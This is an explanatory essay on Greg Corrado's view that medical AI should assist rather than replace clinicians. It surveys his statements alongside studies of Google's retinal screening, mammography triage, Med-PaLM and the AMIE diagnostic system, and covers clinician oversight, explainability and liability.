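# Greg Corrado's view that medical AI should augment rather than replace clinicians

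## Who is Greg Corrado, and what has Corrado said AI should do for clinicians?

Greg Corrado is an American computer scientist and neuroscientist who co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research team, and later led the company's research on AI in health care. Since 2017, in talks, interviews and articles, Corrado has described medical AI as a tool that helps doctors, nurses and other carers look after people. Many executives describe their products this way, but Corrado's view merits closer attention because Corrado also oversaw the building of several such systems, including software that checks retinal photographs for disease and Med-PaLM, Google's family of medical question-answering language models.

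Corrado studied physics at Princeton and then took a doctorate in neuroscience at Stanford, with a thesis on mathematical models of how primates choose between options of different value. According to *Greg Corrado*, an encyclopedia entry of March 2026, Corrado then worked on brain-inspired computing at IBM before joining Google in 2010. Google Brain, which Corrado started with Jeff Dean and Andrew Ng, became known in 2012, when a neural network running on 16,000 processors learned to recognize cats in unlabelled YouTube stills. Corrado also worked on RankBrain, a machine-learning part of Google Search, and on Smart Reply, which suggests replies to email in Gmail. Smart Reply is a small precedent for the medical work because the user decides whether to send the suggested reply.

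Corrado turned to medicine in the second half of the 2010s. An early biography at Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings technology companies together with outside groups, lists "expanded healthcare availability" among the research efforts Corrado was leading. Corrado signed an article as Head of Health AI in March 2022, and *Being Human in the Age of AI* (2023), a podcast from Google's venture-capital arm, GV, still used that title in August 2023. The 2026 encyclopedia entry calls Corrado "a Distinguished Scientist at Google" who "led" the Health AI division. Google Research's undated staff page, *Greg Corrado*, gives no health title either, though it lists papers up to 2025, most of them on medicine. Corrado is probably still at Google and no longer runs the health group, but the past tense in an encyclopedia entry is weak evidence that the role has ended.

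### Augmentation and autonomy

Augmentation means using AI to help a clinician, who still makes the decision. Autonomous medical AI makes or carries out a clinical decision without a clinician approving it first.

In an example of augmentation that Corrado gave to GV, software flags something suspicious on an X-ray, and a radiologist then looks at the image and judges whether the suspicion is right. The same software, with the same training and accuracy, would be autonomous medical AI if it wrote the report and sent it to the patient's doctor before any radiologist had seen the image. A hospital can also move from augmentation to autonomy without announcing it. If the radiologist looks only at the flagged images, the software alone has in effect classified all the others as normal.

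*Triaging mammography with artificial intelligence* (2025), which Google Research lists among Corrado's papers, tested AI as an aid to radiologists rather than a replacement for them. Many breast centres cannot give patients their mammogram results on the same day. Friedewald and colleagues randomly assigned 1,000 people either to usual care or to a group in which an AI system selected some mammograms for a radiologist to read during the same visit. With usual care, patients waited an average of 25.6 days for further imaging and 55.9 days for a biopsy diagnosis. Prioritisation shortened these waits by 6.4 and 16.8 days respectively. The system changed the order in which radiologists read the mammograms but made no diagnoses, and radiologists read the mammograms it had not selected later.

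Screening for eye disease is harder to place. ARDA, short for Automated Retinal Disease Assessment, is Google's software for finding diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. On the same staff page is a 2025 paper by Brant and colleagues, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, which checked a sample of ARDA's results against the verdicts of US ophthalmologists. Of 3,941 patients with usable photographs, 146 had severe disease. ARDA put 97% of those in the severe group and correctly kept 96.4% of the other patients out of it. Because severe disease is rare, though, even that small error rate produced about as many false alarms as true ones: only 50.7% of the patients whom ARDA graded as severe really were. (The few severe cases that it graded too low, it still graded high enough for a referral.)

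An ophthalmologist who examines the referred patients can identify the false alarms, but patients whom the software clears may never see an ophthalmologist. Unless a person also looks at their photographs, the software alone decides to send them home. The same screening programme can therefore augment the eye doctor and act autonomously for most of the people it screens. If a developer says only that AI "helps doctors", it is unclear which of these roles the developer means.

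### The statements, 2017 to 2023

The record of Corrado's views starts at TEDMED, a conference on health and medicine. In *How doctors can help AI to revolutionize medicine*, Corrado (2017) promised that doctors who embrace AI would "see their healing powers expand more than they have in a hundred years". Sturtz (2018), in *The Doc Bot Will See You Now*, a piece for *Men's Health South Africa*, quoted a fuller and slightly different version, in which the promise goes to doctors who "partner with artificial intelligence as a decision-making aid". An aid to decision-making leaves the decision with the doctor, so this wording is closer to the definition of augmentation than anything else in the early record.

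The reason Corrado gave the audience, as Sturtz reported it, was that practising medicine today "is to weather an information hurricane". On this account, doctors have the skill but lack the time and attention to take in everything relevant to a patient, and a machine that sifts the information helps them use their skill more fully. TEDMED's organisers summed up the talk similarly, from "distilling data insights" to better decisions. They added that doctors and other health professionals "must play a central role" in the change, and the talk's title also describes doctors helping the AI.

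By 2019 Corrado's emphasis had moved to how such tools should reach the clinic. In Michigan Public's *Google Searches For Ways To Put Artificial Intelligence To Use*, an April 2019 report by Richard Harris of the US broadcaster NPR, Corrado said that machine learning applies to every sort of task, including those that "doctors, nurses, clinicians and patients face every day". Corrado also described research as a portfolio of technologies "that you percolate through the academic and scientific community" and then through the clinical community. This order suggests that clinicians should get a tool only after scientists have had the chance to scrutinize it.

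Jessica Mega, then chief medical and scientific officer of Google's sister company Verily, made a rather different case to Harris. Mega compared medical AI to pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, which act on signals from the body. An implantable defibrillator delivers a shock without a cardiologist's approval, so by the definition above it is about as autonomous as a medical device can be, though it is not usually an AI. Patients have long accepted it. Nothing Corrado told NPR rules out such devices, but the tasks Corrado mentioned were ones that people do with a machine's help.

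Google also had a financial motive. John Moore, an industry analyst, told Harris that health care was about a fifth of US GDP and hard for any large technology company to ignore. Google needed credibility with doctors, which gave it a strong reason to present its products as help for them. This motive doesn't make the view wrong, but it does make warm phrases about clinicians weaker evidence of what Corrado thinks than the particular uses Corrado chose to describe.

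Those uses are clearer in *The Check Up*, where Corrado (2022) announced a batch of Google projects in March 2022 and said the company was giving clinicians "easy-to-use tools to help them better care for patients". ARDA was by then screening 350 patients a day. Earlier-stage projects aimed to detect diabetes-related disease from photographs of the outside of the eye and to pick up heart murmurs with a phone's microphone held to the chest. Patients may use these tools themselves. Corrado wrote of a future in which people, "with the help of their doctors", could understand their conditions and make decisions about them from home. The patient would decide with help from both the doctor and the machine, whereas in his 2017 TEDMED talk the doctor decided with the machine's help. The day after the announcement, the health news site STAT published Casey Ross's interview with Corrado under the headline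 "Humility over hype".

The best-known wording of Corrado's view dates from February 2023, when he and Yossi Matias, a Google vice president, reviewed the year's health research in *Google Research, 2022 & beyond*. Corrado and Matias (2023) opened with their conviction that AI will benefit society because it can "assist, complement, and empower" people in nearly every line of work. They then said the opportunity was nowhere greater than in health care and medicine, so it is fair to apply the phrase to clinicians, although they wrote it about people in general.

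Most of the article is about how slowly and carefully this has to happen. Corrado and Matias contrasted health with the "launch and iterate" habit of consumer technology. They wrote that machine-learning systems must "discover their best uses in the health workflows" and earn the trust of professionals and patients, and that technology companies should not attempt this without expert health partners. Six years passed between the first paper on the algorithm for diabetic eye disease and a study of the working system in community screening. They were just as cautious about Med-PaLM, then two months old, describing it as a research system and not a finished product.

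Their longest example is ultrasound in pregnancy. Up to half of women in low- and middle-income countries get no scan. Cheap handheld probes are now available, but too few people can operate them and read the images. Google's researchers and their partners in the US and Zambia built a system for novices. After a few hours of training, a midwife or nurse sweeps the probe across the mother's abdomen. Software then estimates the age of the fetus and detects whether it is lying in the wrong position, about as accurately as the clinical standard for professional sonographers.

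"Empower" describes what happens to the midwife well, but it applies less obviously to the sonographer, whose skilled work the software now does. This hardly matters in a village with no sonographer, where nobody is displaced and the alternative is no scan at all. But a city hospital that employs sonographers could buy the same system for other reasons. Corrado and Matias did not discuss that case, and their argument for the tool, which is based on the shortage, does not apply to it.

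### A design aim and a forecast about jobs

None of Corrado's statements quoted here contains the phrase "augment, not replace", though it is a convenient label for them. OneCerebral's *How AI is revolutionizing healthcare*, a newsletter digest of the August 2023 GV interview, describes AI's role as "to augment, rather than replace, human capabilities in caregiving", but those are the digest writer's words. Corrado told GV that Google wanted tools that "assist, support and extend people's ability to provide care for each other". The February article does use the verb "augment", but in saying that ultrasound will augment a phone's built-in sensors.

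Two of Corrado's colleagues did talk about replacement. In August 2023, Michael Howell, Google's chief clinical officer and an intensive-care physician, said on a medical-education podcast, Osmosis' *What AI's Rapid Progress Means for Healthcare and Health Information* (2023), that he did not expect AI to replace doctors, but did expect that "doctors who use AI are going to replace doctors who don't". Six weeks later Karen DeSalvo, Google's chief health officer and also a physician, made almost the same prediction in *How AI can improve health for everyone, everywhere* (2023) and extended it to "other health team members". She reasoned that health care needs human judgement and a grasp of context, such as recognising what a patient implies but doesn't say, or knowing which burdens of illness go with living in a certain postcode.

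These forecasts are about who will have work, and both predict that some clinicians will lose out to others. Corrado, by contrast, mostly tells the people who build AI what to aim for, but has also made predictions. One is the TEDMED promise, which is about what doctors will be able to do and doesn't cover doctors who decline AI's help. Corrado and Matias ended their article by predicting that technology and medical knowledge will keep changing, while "the people caring for each other" will stay the same. This prediction comes closest to denying that machines will take over, but it doesn't mention any particular profession or number of jobs.

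The difference affects what evidence would count against each view. If hospitals dismissed half their radiologists over the next decade because software had taken over reading scans, Howell and DeSalvo would have been wrong. Corrado's aim would have gone unmet, but it could still be a good aim. Evidence that doctors make worse decisions with an AI tool than without one would seriously weaken Corrado's view but leave the forecast about jobs largely unaffected.

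Augmentation alone does not protect jobs either. Suppose an AI tool lets a radiologist read twice as many scans in a day while still personally approving every report. A hospital whose number of scans stays the same would then need half as many radiologists.

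## How does Corrado think clinicians should oversee and use AI?

A radiologist who approves every report is overseeing the software only if she can tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. Corrado explained most fully what that requires in the August 2023 interview with GV. When the hosts asked which safety features his team had considered before applying deep learning to medicine, he began by saying that health care is "fundamentally a human-human interaction".

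In Corrado's argument, the patient trusts the doctor and the doctor trusts the tools, so the patient is safe only if the doctor's trust is well placed. He therefore wanted AI to be "a collaborator and a partner and a trusted tool that the caregiver understands", including its limits. The caregiver has to be able to ask why the system gave an answer and then decide whether to accept it. Corrado never used the word "overrule", but asking a radiologist "do you agree?" only makes sense if the radiologist may say no.

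One can accept the premise and still doubt Corrado's conclusion. Doctors rely on blood analysers every day without examining how the machine produced each result, and nobody thinks this makes care less human. Patients may not mind either. Emma Beede, a Google researcher, watched nurses use the company's eye-screening software in Thailand. She told *MIT Technology Review* for its April 2020 report *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that patients cared less about whether a person or a machine read their images than about how the visit would go.

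*AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the October 2025 report by Angus, Khera and colleagues on a summit convened by the medical journal *JAMA*, offers a good answer. Clinicians can use a CT scan without understanding the scanner because it only supplies information, whereas an AI tool also contributes to the judgement. This distinction supports Corrado's view when software proposes a diagnosis. It supports his view less when a tool estimates fetal age from an ultrasound sweep, because such a tool is much more like a blood analyser.

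### What to know before using a tool

Corrado's first requirement is data that fit the purpose. Machine learning works by imitation, so a system can reproduce flaws in the care recorded in its training data, such as the neglect of some group of patients. Developers cannot avoid this by choosing newer records, because training data always come from the past. Corrado told GV that developers can compare the patients in the data with those the system will serve, look for gaps, and fill them in later versions. He did not think anyone could declare a system free of bias for every use. A developer can check for bias in a particular job, such as reading mammograms for breast screening, and has to check again before using the system for another population or task.

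Corrado used "transparency" to mean general knowledge about a system: what data went into it, what it is for, roughly how it works and how well it performs. He also wanted clinicians to recognise the signs that the tool is failing. A good manual could provide most of this before clinicians use the tool with patients, but it can't provide explainability, which concerns a single case.

### Questioning a single answer

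In Corrado's example of the flagged X-ray, the radiologist asks what is suspicious about the image, and the software marks a patch and drafts a description of what looks unusual there. The radiologist then checks whether the patch does look unusual and whether the description fits. The result goes into a larger decision, together with factors "well beyond the scope of any modern AI".

He did not list those factors, but a patient's earlier images are an obvious one. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports the GEMINI study, in which AI flagged 1,345 mammograms for an extra look. Senior readers were plainly willing to overrule the software, dismissing more than half of these after checking the women's previous mammograms, which it could not take into account. They recalled only 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer, about the same proportion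 as in the centre's routine screening.

The explanation has to be the kind a colleague would give, not an account of the billions of numerical operations behind an answer, which nobody reading an X-ray wants. A mark on the image can expose software that reaches its answers for a bad reason. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019), a review that Corrado co-wrote, described pneumonia software that had learned to associate the disease with portable X-ray machines. If such software marked a corner of the image well away from the lungs, a radiologist would spot the problem at once. Kelly and colleagues also warned that the most accurate models were often the hardest to explain.

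Alex Wiltschko, one of the GV hosts, asked whether the algorithm itself should cite evidence or whether a separate system should do it. Corrado described a spectrum. At one end, the system shows its reasoning and cites its evidence from the start. At the other, engineers optimise a system to get the right answer, and a separate "auditor" works out afterwards how it got there and what supports the conclusion. Corrado found some separation comforting for the time being, but he expected conversation to become the main way of using these systems. People like to work that way, and a doctor in conversation can ask for a kind of explanation that nobody has requested before, while a separate auditor may offer only the kinds its designers thought of.

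This is the weakest part of the argument. Errors don't become easier to catch when a conversation is natural and flexible. Corrado left users to judge whether an answer is satisfying, whether it makes sense and whether they can see the evidence. Of these, only the evidence gives the doctor something independent to check. A fluent answer can pass the first two tests while being wrong, and if the same model writes both the finding and its justification, both can contain the same mistake.

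Corrado discussed that check in terms of groundedness, which is how closely generated text keeps to the facts and evidence of the case. If a patient tells her doctor that she has stopped taking her blood-pressure tablets, an AI-drafted note might read well but wrongly list them as current medication. Corrado told GV that doctors could not yet assume everything in such a draft was factual. A doctor should be able to say "show me the references" and go straight to the evidence.

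Two years later, Angus and colleagues reported that health systems were very rapidly adopting AI scribes, which draft notes from the conversation between doctor and patient. Published evaluations had looked mostly at satisfaction and workflow, and much less at the quality of care. For now, groundedness depends a good deal on doctors reading the drafts carefully, although a scribe's main attraction is saving them time on notes.

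### After the tool is in use

Corrado warned that even a well-tested AI system may behave unpredictably when it encounters cases unlike those it was trained on. He proposed continuing to track how its predictions turn out, as an extension of existing post-market monitoring for medical devices.

The study of ARDA in India by Brant and colleagues illustrates the work involved. About once a quarter, the researchers drew some 400 photographs at random, and three US ophthalmologists graded each one. Over four and a half years and 45 sites, the samples covered 4,537 of the roughly 600,000 patients ARDA had screened. The researchers called the process costly but still urged every maker of medical AI to publish such figures. Their own figures probably overstate ARDA's performance a little, because they kept only the images on which all three graders reached a consensus, which excluded some of the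 hardest cases.

Few hospitals could validate AI tools themselves. Angus and colleagues quoted Robert Califf, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as saying he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical care. That leaves much of the checking to manufacturers, who have an interest in the result.

Corrado also learned from monitoring that doctors were comfortable using AI tools off label, meaning for patients or conditions outside the approved use, as they routinely do with drugs. He called this the most surprising lesson. He had expected doctors to use a system only for the purpose its makers described, but now thought it naive to expect that stating the purpose would make everyone stick to it. Developers can either support doctors in exploring how a tool behaves in other uses or build guardrails that detect unintended uses, and Corrado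 did not say which was better.

Angus and colleagues thought that the uncertainty about benefits and harms could be considerably greater for an AI tool used off label than for a drug. Off-label use also weakens transparency, since the accuracy figures a doctor has read apply to the intended use. A generative system can do so many things that it is hard to say what its intended use is.

### Eye screening in Thailand

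Google took its eye-screening software to Thailand some years before the interview and learned how much depends on the clinic. About 200 retinal specialists there served some 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. Results typically came back within one to two weeks, according to *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020), though *MIT Technology Review* put the wait at up to ten weeks. The software could in principle produce a result in under ten minutes.

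Over eight months the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics, where they watched nurses at work and interviewed them. Most of the nurses felt able to spot diabetic eye disease but not to grade its severity, and they hoped to learn from the software. Several also said that doctors dismissed their readings ("They don't believe us," one nurse said) and wanted the software's results as proof.

The software sped up screening when it worked, but its developers had trained it on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse thought their eyes were healthy. Nurses also lost time retaking or editing photographs. Slow internet connections delayed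 the uploads, and one nurse described patients who had waited since 6 a.m. while the clinic screened only ten in two hours.

The AI's refusal to guess from a blurred image is sensible in a laboratory, but in these clinics it overrode the nurse, who had the patient in front of her, and turned her doubtful photograph into an automatic referral. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the team changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral. The team was also considering whether to train nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases. Corrado's argument supports both ideas, but the study came three years before the interview, so it is more likely to be one of the sources of his view than a test of it.

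*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) is a larger study that measured accuracy. Between December 2018 and March 2020, the software screened patients at nine Thai primary-care sites and recommended referrals on the spot, while regional retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure. Among the 7,651 patients analysed, the software detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease and the specialists checking it detected 84.8%, judged against the diagnoses of a separate panel of retina specialists. Both correctly cleared about 95% of patients without sight-threatening disease.

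The people overseeing the software missed more disease than it did, so they are a weaker safeguard than the word "oversight" suggests. The study also left the benefit to patients uncertain. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, pointed out that it was still unknown whether immediate results made patients more likely to keep their referral appointments.

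"We need to design AI around humans, not the other way around," according to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*, which summarises an article on ARDA that Corrado co-wrote. ARDA still fell short of this on image quality. In the Indian sample, which runs to 2023, it called 20.9% of images ungradable for retinopathy, compared with 13.1% for the ophthalmologists. For patients over 60, ARDA's figure was 32.5%. The Indian programme also referred patients whose images were ungradable.

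### A flag without an explanation

In the randomised mammography trial by Friedewald and colleagues, AI had a much narrower job. The software scored each mammogram between 0 and 1, compared the score with a fixed threshold, and sent the hospital only a label of priority or non-priority. Radiologists tried to read priority cases within 30 minutes so that the women could have any further imaging before going home. Radiologists made every decision about imaging or a biopsy.

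Some of the reduction in waiting times must come from reading mammograms immediately, regardless of which ones the hospital picks. To isolate the AI's contribution, the researchers simulated choosing the same number of mammograms at random. The AI's selection included 45% more of the women who needed further imaging than the random one did, although the margin of error ran from no improvement to 84%. The AI also picked out cancers better, but that comparison included only three cancers, too few to conclude much.

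The choice of threshold worked out less well. It would have given priority to 14.4% of women in the hospital's old records, but it gave priority to 28% in the trial, so staff had about twice as many urgent readings as planned.

The radiologists had a user guide that covered the software's purpose, its possible results and its accuracy on past cases from their own hospital. This is what Corrado means by transparency. They did not have explainability, because the researchers withheld the reason for each flag and its location in the breast to limit the AI's influence on the reading. An explanation helps a radiologist check the AI, but it also influences where the radiologist looks and what they see. Corrado discussed only the benefit for checking with GV.

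Withholding the explanation also has a drawback. A radiologist saw nothing on the mammogram of one 72-year-old woman in the usual-care group, but an MRI, done because she had dense breasts, then revealed an early cancer. When the researchers later ran the software on her mammogram, it marked her as a priority. In the other group, her mammogram would have been read sooner, but the radiologist would still have had no hint of where to look.

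An AI flag may influence radiologists even when it comes without advice about the image itself. In *Prospective deployment of AI-based risk stratification to enable expedited mammography workflow*, Chung, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested a similar scheme at a US hospital with many publicly insured and uninsured patients, and also withheld image-level advice from the radiologists. Radiologists called back 31% of the women in the fast-track group for more imaging, compared with 21.5% of women with similarly high AI risk scores on days when the scheme was not running. Chung and colleagues thought radiologists may have been more inclined to order imaging because they knew the patient was high risk and because she was still there.

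Despite this, Corrado's demand for explanations can still hold if it applies only where a clinician has to weigh the software's findings. For example, a radiologist needs reasons to agree with the software that a lump is suspicious, but not to look at a mammogram sooner because the software moved it up the queue.

### Who is liable?

Corrado's remarks to GV about accountability mostly concerned the pace of change. When a host asked what people should worry about over the next ten years, he named misunderstandings about what a system can and should do, and people who oversell the technology before it is ready. He wanted open scientific measurement, wide participation in shaping and regulating AI, and "the right kind of speedometer and braking system", but he did not say who should control the brakes.

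Neither Corrado nor the hosts asked who is liable when a patient is harmed. In the example of the flagged X-ray, the patient may have a needless operation if the radiologist believes a false alarm, or go without cancer treatment if the radiologist dismisses a correct warning. The injured patient could sue the radiologist, the hospital or the software's developer. Angus and colleagues named the same three and found little case law to settle which of them would be liable. They added that clinicians and health systems may also be liable for failing to use AI as its benefits become better established.

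Augmentation may leave clinicians more exposed to blame, because the developer can argue that a clinician who makes the decision is responsible for it. Explainability could help the developer, since the hospital's records would show what the software pointed out and that the radiologist disagreed. A radiologist who worries about such a record has a reason to follow the software against her own judgement, but Corrado's scheme relies on her being free to overrule it.

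Liability is simpler for at least one autonomous system. IDx-DR, which in 2018 became the first autonomous diagnostic AI to win FDA approval, reads retinal photographs without a doctor's review at the point of care. Its manufacturer accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as exceptional. A hospital that wanted similar cover for radiologists who use AI as an aid would probably have to negotiate it with the developer.

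## Did the view hold as language models grew more capable?

Corrado's advice on checking AI grew mostly out of single-purpose software that reads images. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text, can answer questions and hold a conversation about almost any medical topic, which is much closer to a doctor's everyday work. Google's Med-PaLM was the first AI system to reach a pass mark on questions like those in the US medical licensing exam, and Corrado worked on every version of it.

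A typical question describes a patient's symptoms and medication and asks, for example, which complication is most likely. The pass mark is about 60%. According to Google Research's *Med-PaLM*, the first version scored 67.6% and Med-PaLM 2, which followed within months, scored 86.5%. Physicians also preferred Med-PaLM 2's written answers to consumers' health questions over other physicians' answers on eight of nine criteria.

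Corrado did not think the models' exam scores made them ready for use with patients. In February 2023 he and Matias wrote that a passing mark "falls well short of the safety and accuracy required" for answering medical questions in real use. Less than three weeks later Matias and Corrado (2023), in *Our latest health AI research updates*, announced that Med-PaLM 2 had gained nearly 20 points to reach 85%, the level of an "expert" doctor. But they still reported "significant gaps" after clinicians and lay people had assessed the models' answers on 14 criteria, including factual accuracy, bias and possible harm. A high exam score does not show that a model is ready for patients, because an exam question supplies all the relevant facts, while a patient may not mention chest pain until the end of the visit.

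The March article ended with the "enormous potential for AI to augment diagnostic and treatment planning processes". This was one of the closest Corrado came to the usual label for his view, though the sentence is about augmenting processes rather than people. The article's example was radiotherapy, where clinicians can spend up to seven hours marking the boundary between cancer and healthy tissue on one patient's CT scans. Google was working with the Mayo Clinic on software to help with this.

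By July 2023 Google was also testing Med-PaLM 2 at the Mayo Clinic. Corrado told the *Wall Street Journal* that he did not feel such technology was "yet at a place" where he would want it "in my family's health care journey" (quoted in Shin, 2023, *Google wants its A.I. to transform health care next*). The word "yet" makes this a judgement about readiness, so a good enough model would remove the objection.

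A month later, Corrado told GV that health care is "fundamentally a human-human interaction". Unlike the argument that models weren't ready, this claim doesn't depend on models making mistakes, so no exam score could refute it. In 2023 he had both reasons for keeping a clinician in charge. As the models improved, the argument from readiness weakened, and his view had to rely more on the argument from human contact.

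Google offered its cloud customers MedLM, a family of models that drew on Med-PaLM 2, for work ranging from "basic tasks to complex workflows". A hospital could use these models to summarise documents without contradicting Corrado's remark, but using them to choose treatments would be much harder to reconcile with it. Google Research warned that an LLM could do far more harm in diagnosing or treating an illness than in giving information about one.

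### Three epochs and a last talk

*Three epochs of artificial intelligence in health care*, which Corrado published in *JAMA* in January 2024 with the Google physicians Howell and DeSalvo (Howell, Corrado and DeSalvo, 2024), divides the field into three periods. AI 1.0 works from probabilities or from human knowledge written down as rules. AI 2.0 is deep learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples to do one task, usually classifying or predicting something. Google's eye-screening software is an example. AI 3.0 covers generative AI and the large general-purpose models behind it, which can do new tasks without retraining. For example, the same model can write a note for a specialist and a very different one for the patient's mother.

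The risks also differ. A rule-based program can fail when a patient fits none of the situations its programmers foresaw. A deep-learning model can learn an accidental pattern, as the pneumonia software did with portable X-ray machines. Howell and colleagues warned that AI 3.0 brings new kinds of risk, such as hallucination, in which a model presents something false as fact.

They wrote for health care leaders who have to decide which AI to adopt. Sorting systems by capability and risk shows that one of Corrado's rules had become harder to follow. He had told GV that developers must check a system again before using it for another task, but users can give an AI 3.0 model another task just by typing a request. The sorting does not determine how much of the work a clinician should keep.

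Corrado spoke at The Check Up, Google's annual health event, in 2024. Google describes the talk in one sentence, as an update on generative AI work with partners such as the Mayo Clinic and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which doesn't show whether his view had changed. Google's list of talks from the 2025 event doesn't include one by him, and he appears to have made no public statement on the subject in 2025 or 2026, apart from research papers with many co-authors. Newer systems can still be used to test his view, but their designers' opinions are not evidence of what he now thinks.

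### AMIE and the actors

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system for interviewing patients and reasoning about diagnosis. Its designers trained the first version partly on consultations with an AI-simulated patient. An automated critic gave feedback, AMIE repeated the consultation, and the improved conversations were used in the next round of training.

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians on 159 invented cases. Actors playing the patients held text chats with AMIE and with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 criteria, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. The physicians were at a disadvantage because they were not used to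 consulting by text chat. They also listed about five possible diagnoses on average, while AMIE listed ten. The longer lists don't explain the whole gap in accuracy, though, because AMIE's first choice was also right more often.

One of the follow-up tests bears directly on the picture in Corrado's 2017 TEDMED talk of a machine that sifts information so that a doctor can judge it. Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the physicians' own conversations to diagnose from, and it did about as well with those as with its own. The physicians had therefore asked good enough questions, and AMIE was better at working out what the answers meant. In this study the machine's advantage lay in the judging. (An automated evaluator scored that particular comparison, so it is less secure than the main result.)

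A version of AMIE from July 2025 requires a physician to review its medical advice before the patient receives it. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, designed it to take a history without giving personal medical advice. A second AI agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and removes anything that amounts to a diagnosis or a recommendation. The system then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A primary care physician reads both alongside the full transcript to check whether the transcript supports the draft, and can edit them, approve the message or arrange to talk to the patient.

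This is literally augmentation, since no advice reaches the patient until a physician approves it. Corrado's argument started from the relationship between the patient and the carer. Vedadi and colleagues instead pointed out that regulations reserve diagnosis for licensed professionals, and that physicians already supervise nurse practitioners and physician assistants in much the same way. A physician in this system can approve a message without ever having spoken to the patient, which may satisfy a regulator but leaves very little human interaction.

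In 60 simulated cases, the supervising physicians preferred the AI's drafts to those of clinicians working under the same restrictions, and the final decisions based on the AI's drafts were better. The clinicians had no reason to be practised at taking a history without giving any advice, and Vedadi and colleagues accepted that the study probably underestimated them. The paper also includes an AI draft that didn't mention that the patient might need hospital care. Such an omission is hard for a supervisor to catch because the draft contains no visible error.

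*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) moved on to treatment. It compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 simulated cases, each with three visits by text chat. Specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate at 95% of first visits and 98% of third visits, compared with 72% and 81% for the physicians. AMIE's plans were also more precise, down to the name of an antibiotic, the dose and the number of days. Liévin and colleagues suggested that such systems could eventually give patients continuity of care "either independently or working with clinicians", whereas Corrado never suggested in his published statements that AI could provide care independently.

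All these studies used typing, which suits a language model. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) describes a version of AMIE that works over video calls and runs three AI agents at once. One talks to the patient and looks only at the last five seconds of video, so that it can answer quickly. Another tracks the possible diagnoses and what to ask next. The third watches and listens for signs such as a cough or a tremor and keeps a record of them. Ten physicians and AMIE each consulted with actors on 100 cases. Other physicians rated AMIE as good as or better than the ten physicians at history-taking, diagnosis, management and physical examination.

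The actors preferred AMIE's way of assessing and explaining a condition, but preferred the physicians for rapport and building a partnership. They preferred the physicians on these points even though Nagda and colleagues had asked the physicians to keep their cameras off, because AMIE had no face to show. When doctors could talk instead of type, they regained the lead in the part of medicine that Corrado called fundamental. This only modestly supports his premise, since the patients were actors and nobody measured whether better rapport led to better care.

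### Real patients in Boston

AMIE's first clinical study with real patients ran from April to November 2025 at a large Beth Israel Deaconess primary care practice. *The Lancet* published it in October 2026, but the fullest account is the March preprint by Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*.

The patients had already booked an urgent appointment for a single complaint. Up to five days before it, each had a text chat with AMIE, which asked about the problem and then offered possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen, with instructions to stop it if there was a risk of harm or if the patient became seriously distressed or asked to end it. The physician then talked to the patient and corrected any errors. A different clinician handled the appointment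 and received the transcript and a summary. Of 114 people who started, 100 finished the chat and 98 also attended the appointment.

The supervisors never stopped a chat for safety reasons. Brodeur and colleagues counted three times when a supervisor spoke to the patient about a chat's content. One supervisor asked more about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE for placing a past operation in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), a report on the *Lancet* version, says that supervisors corrected or supplemented up to six chats. Both figures are low, but no stops in 100 chats is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which would be a lot of patients in a busy clinic.

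Eight weeks later, three physicians reviewed the patients' records to determine each patient's diagnosis. AMIE's list included the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Physicians who didn't know whose work they were judging rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the clinicians', though the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of examining the patient and reading both the medical record and AMIE's transcript.

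In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, they said they had not had a chance to look at AMIE's transcript before the appointment. They found it helpful in 33 of the other 44 visits, and in interviews several compared AMIE's work to a third-year medical student's. A student's notes do little harm if the doctor skips them and takes the history again, but the transcript would matter much more in a clinic that had shortened its appointments because AMIE had already asked the questions.

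Two findings raise problems for Corrado's ideas about oversight. He wanted clinicians to be able to ask why a system gave its answer, and showing its reasoning is one way to allow that. Brodeur and colleagues analysed AMIE's reasoning and found that its confidence rose during a conversation whether or not it was heading for the right diagnosis. They concluded that simply showing physicians the reasoning would probably not help them diagnose better. Corrado also advised hospitals to compare the patients in a system's training data with their own. This version of AMIE ran on Google's general Gemini models with no extra medical training, so a hospital could not easily make that comparison.

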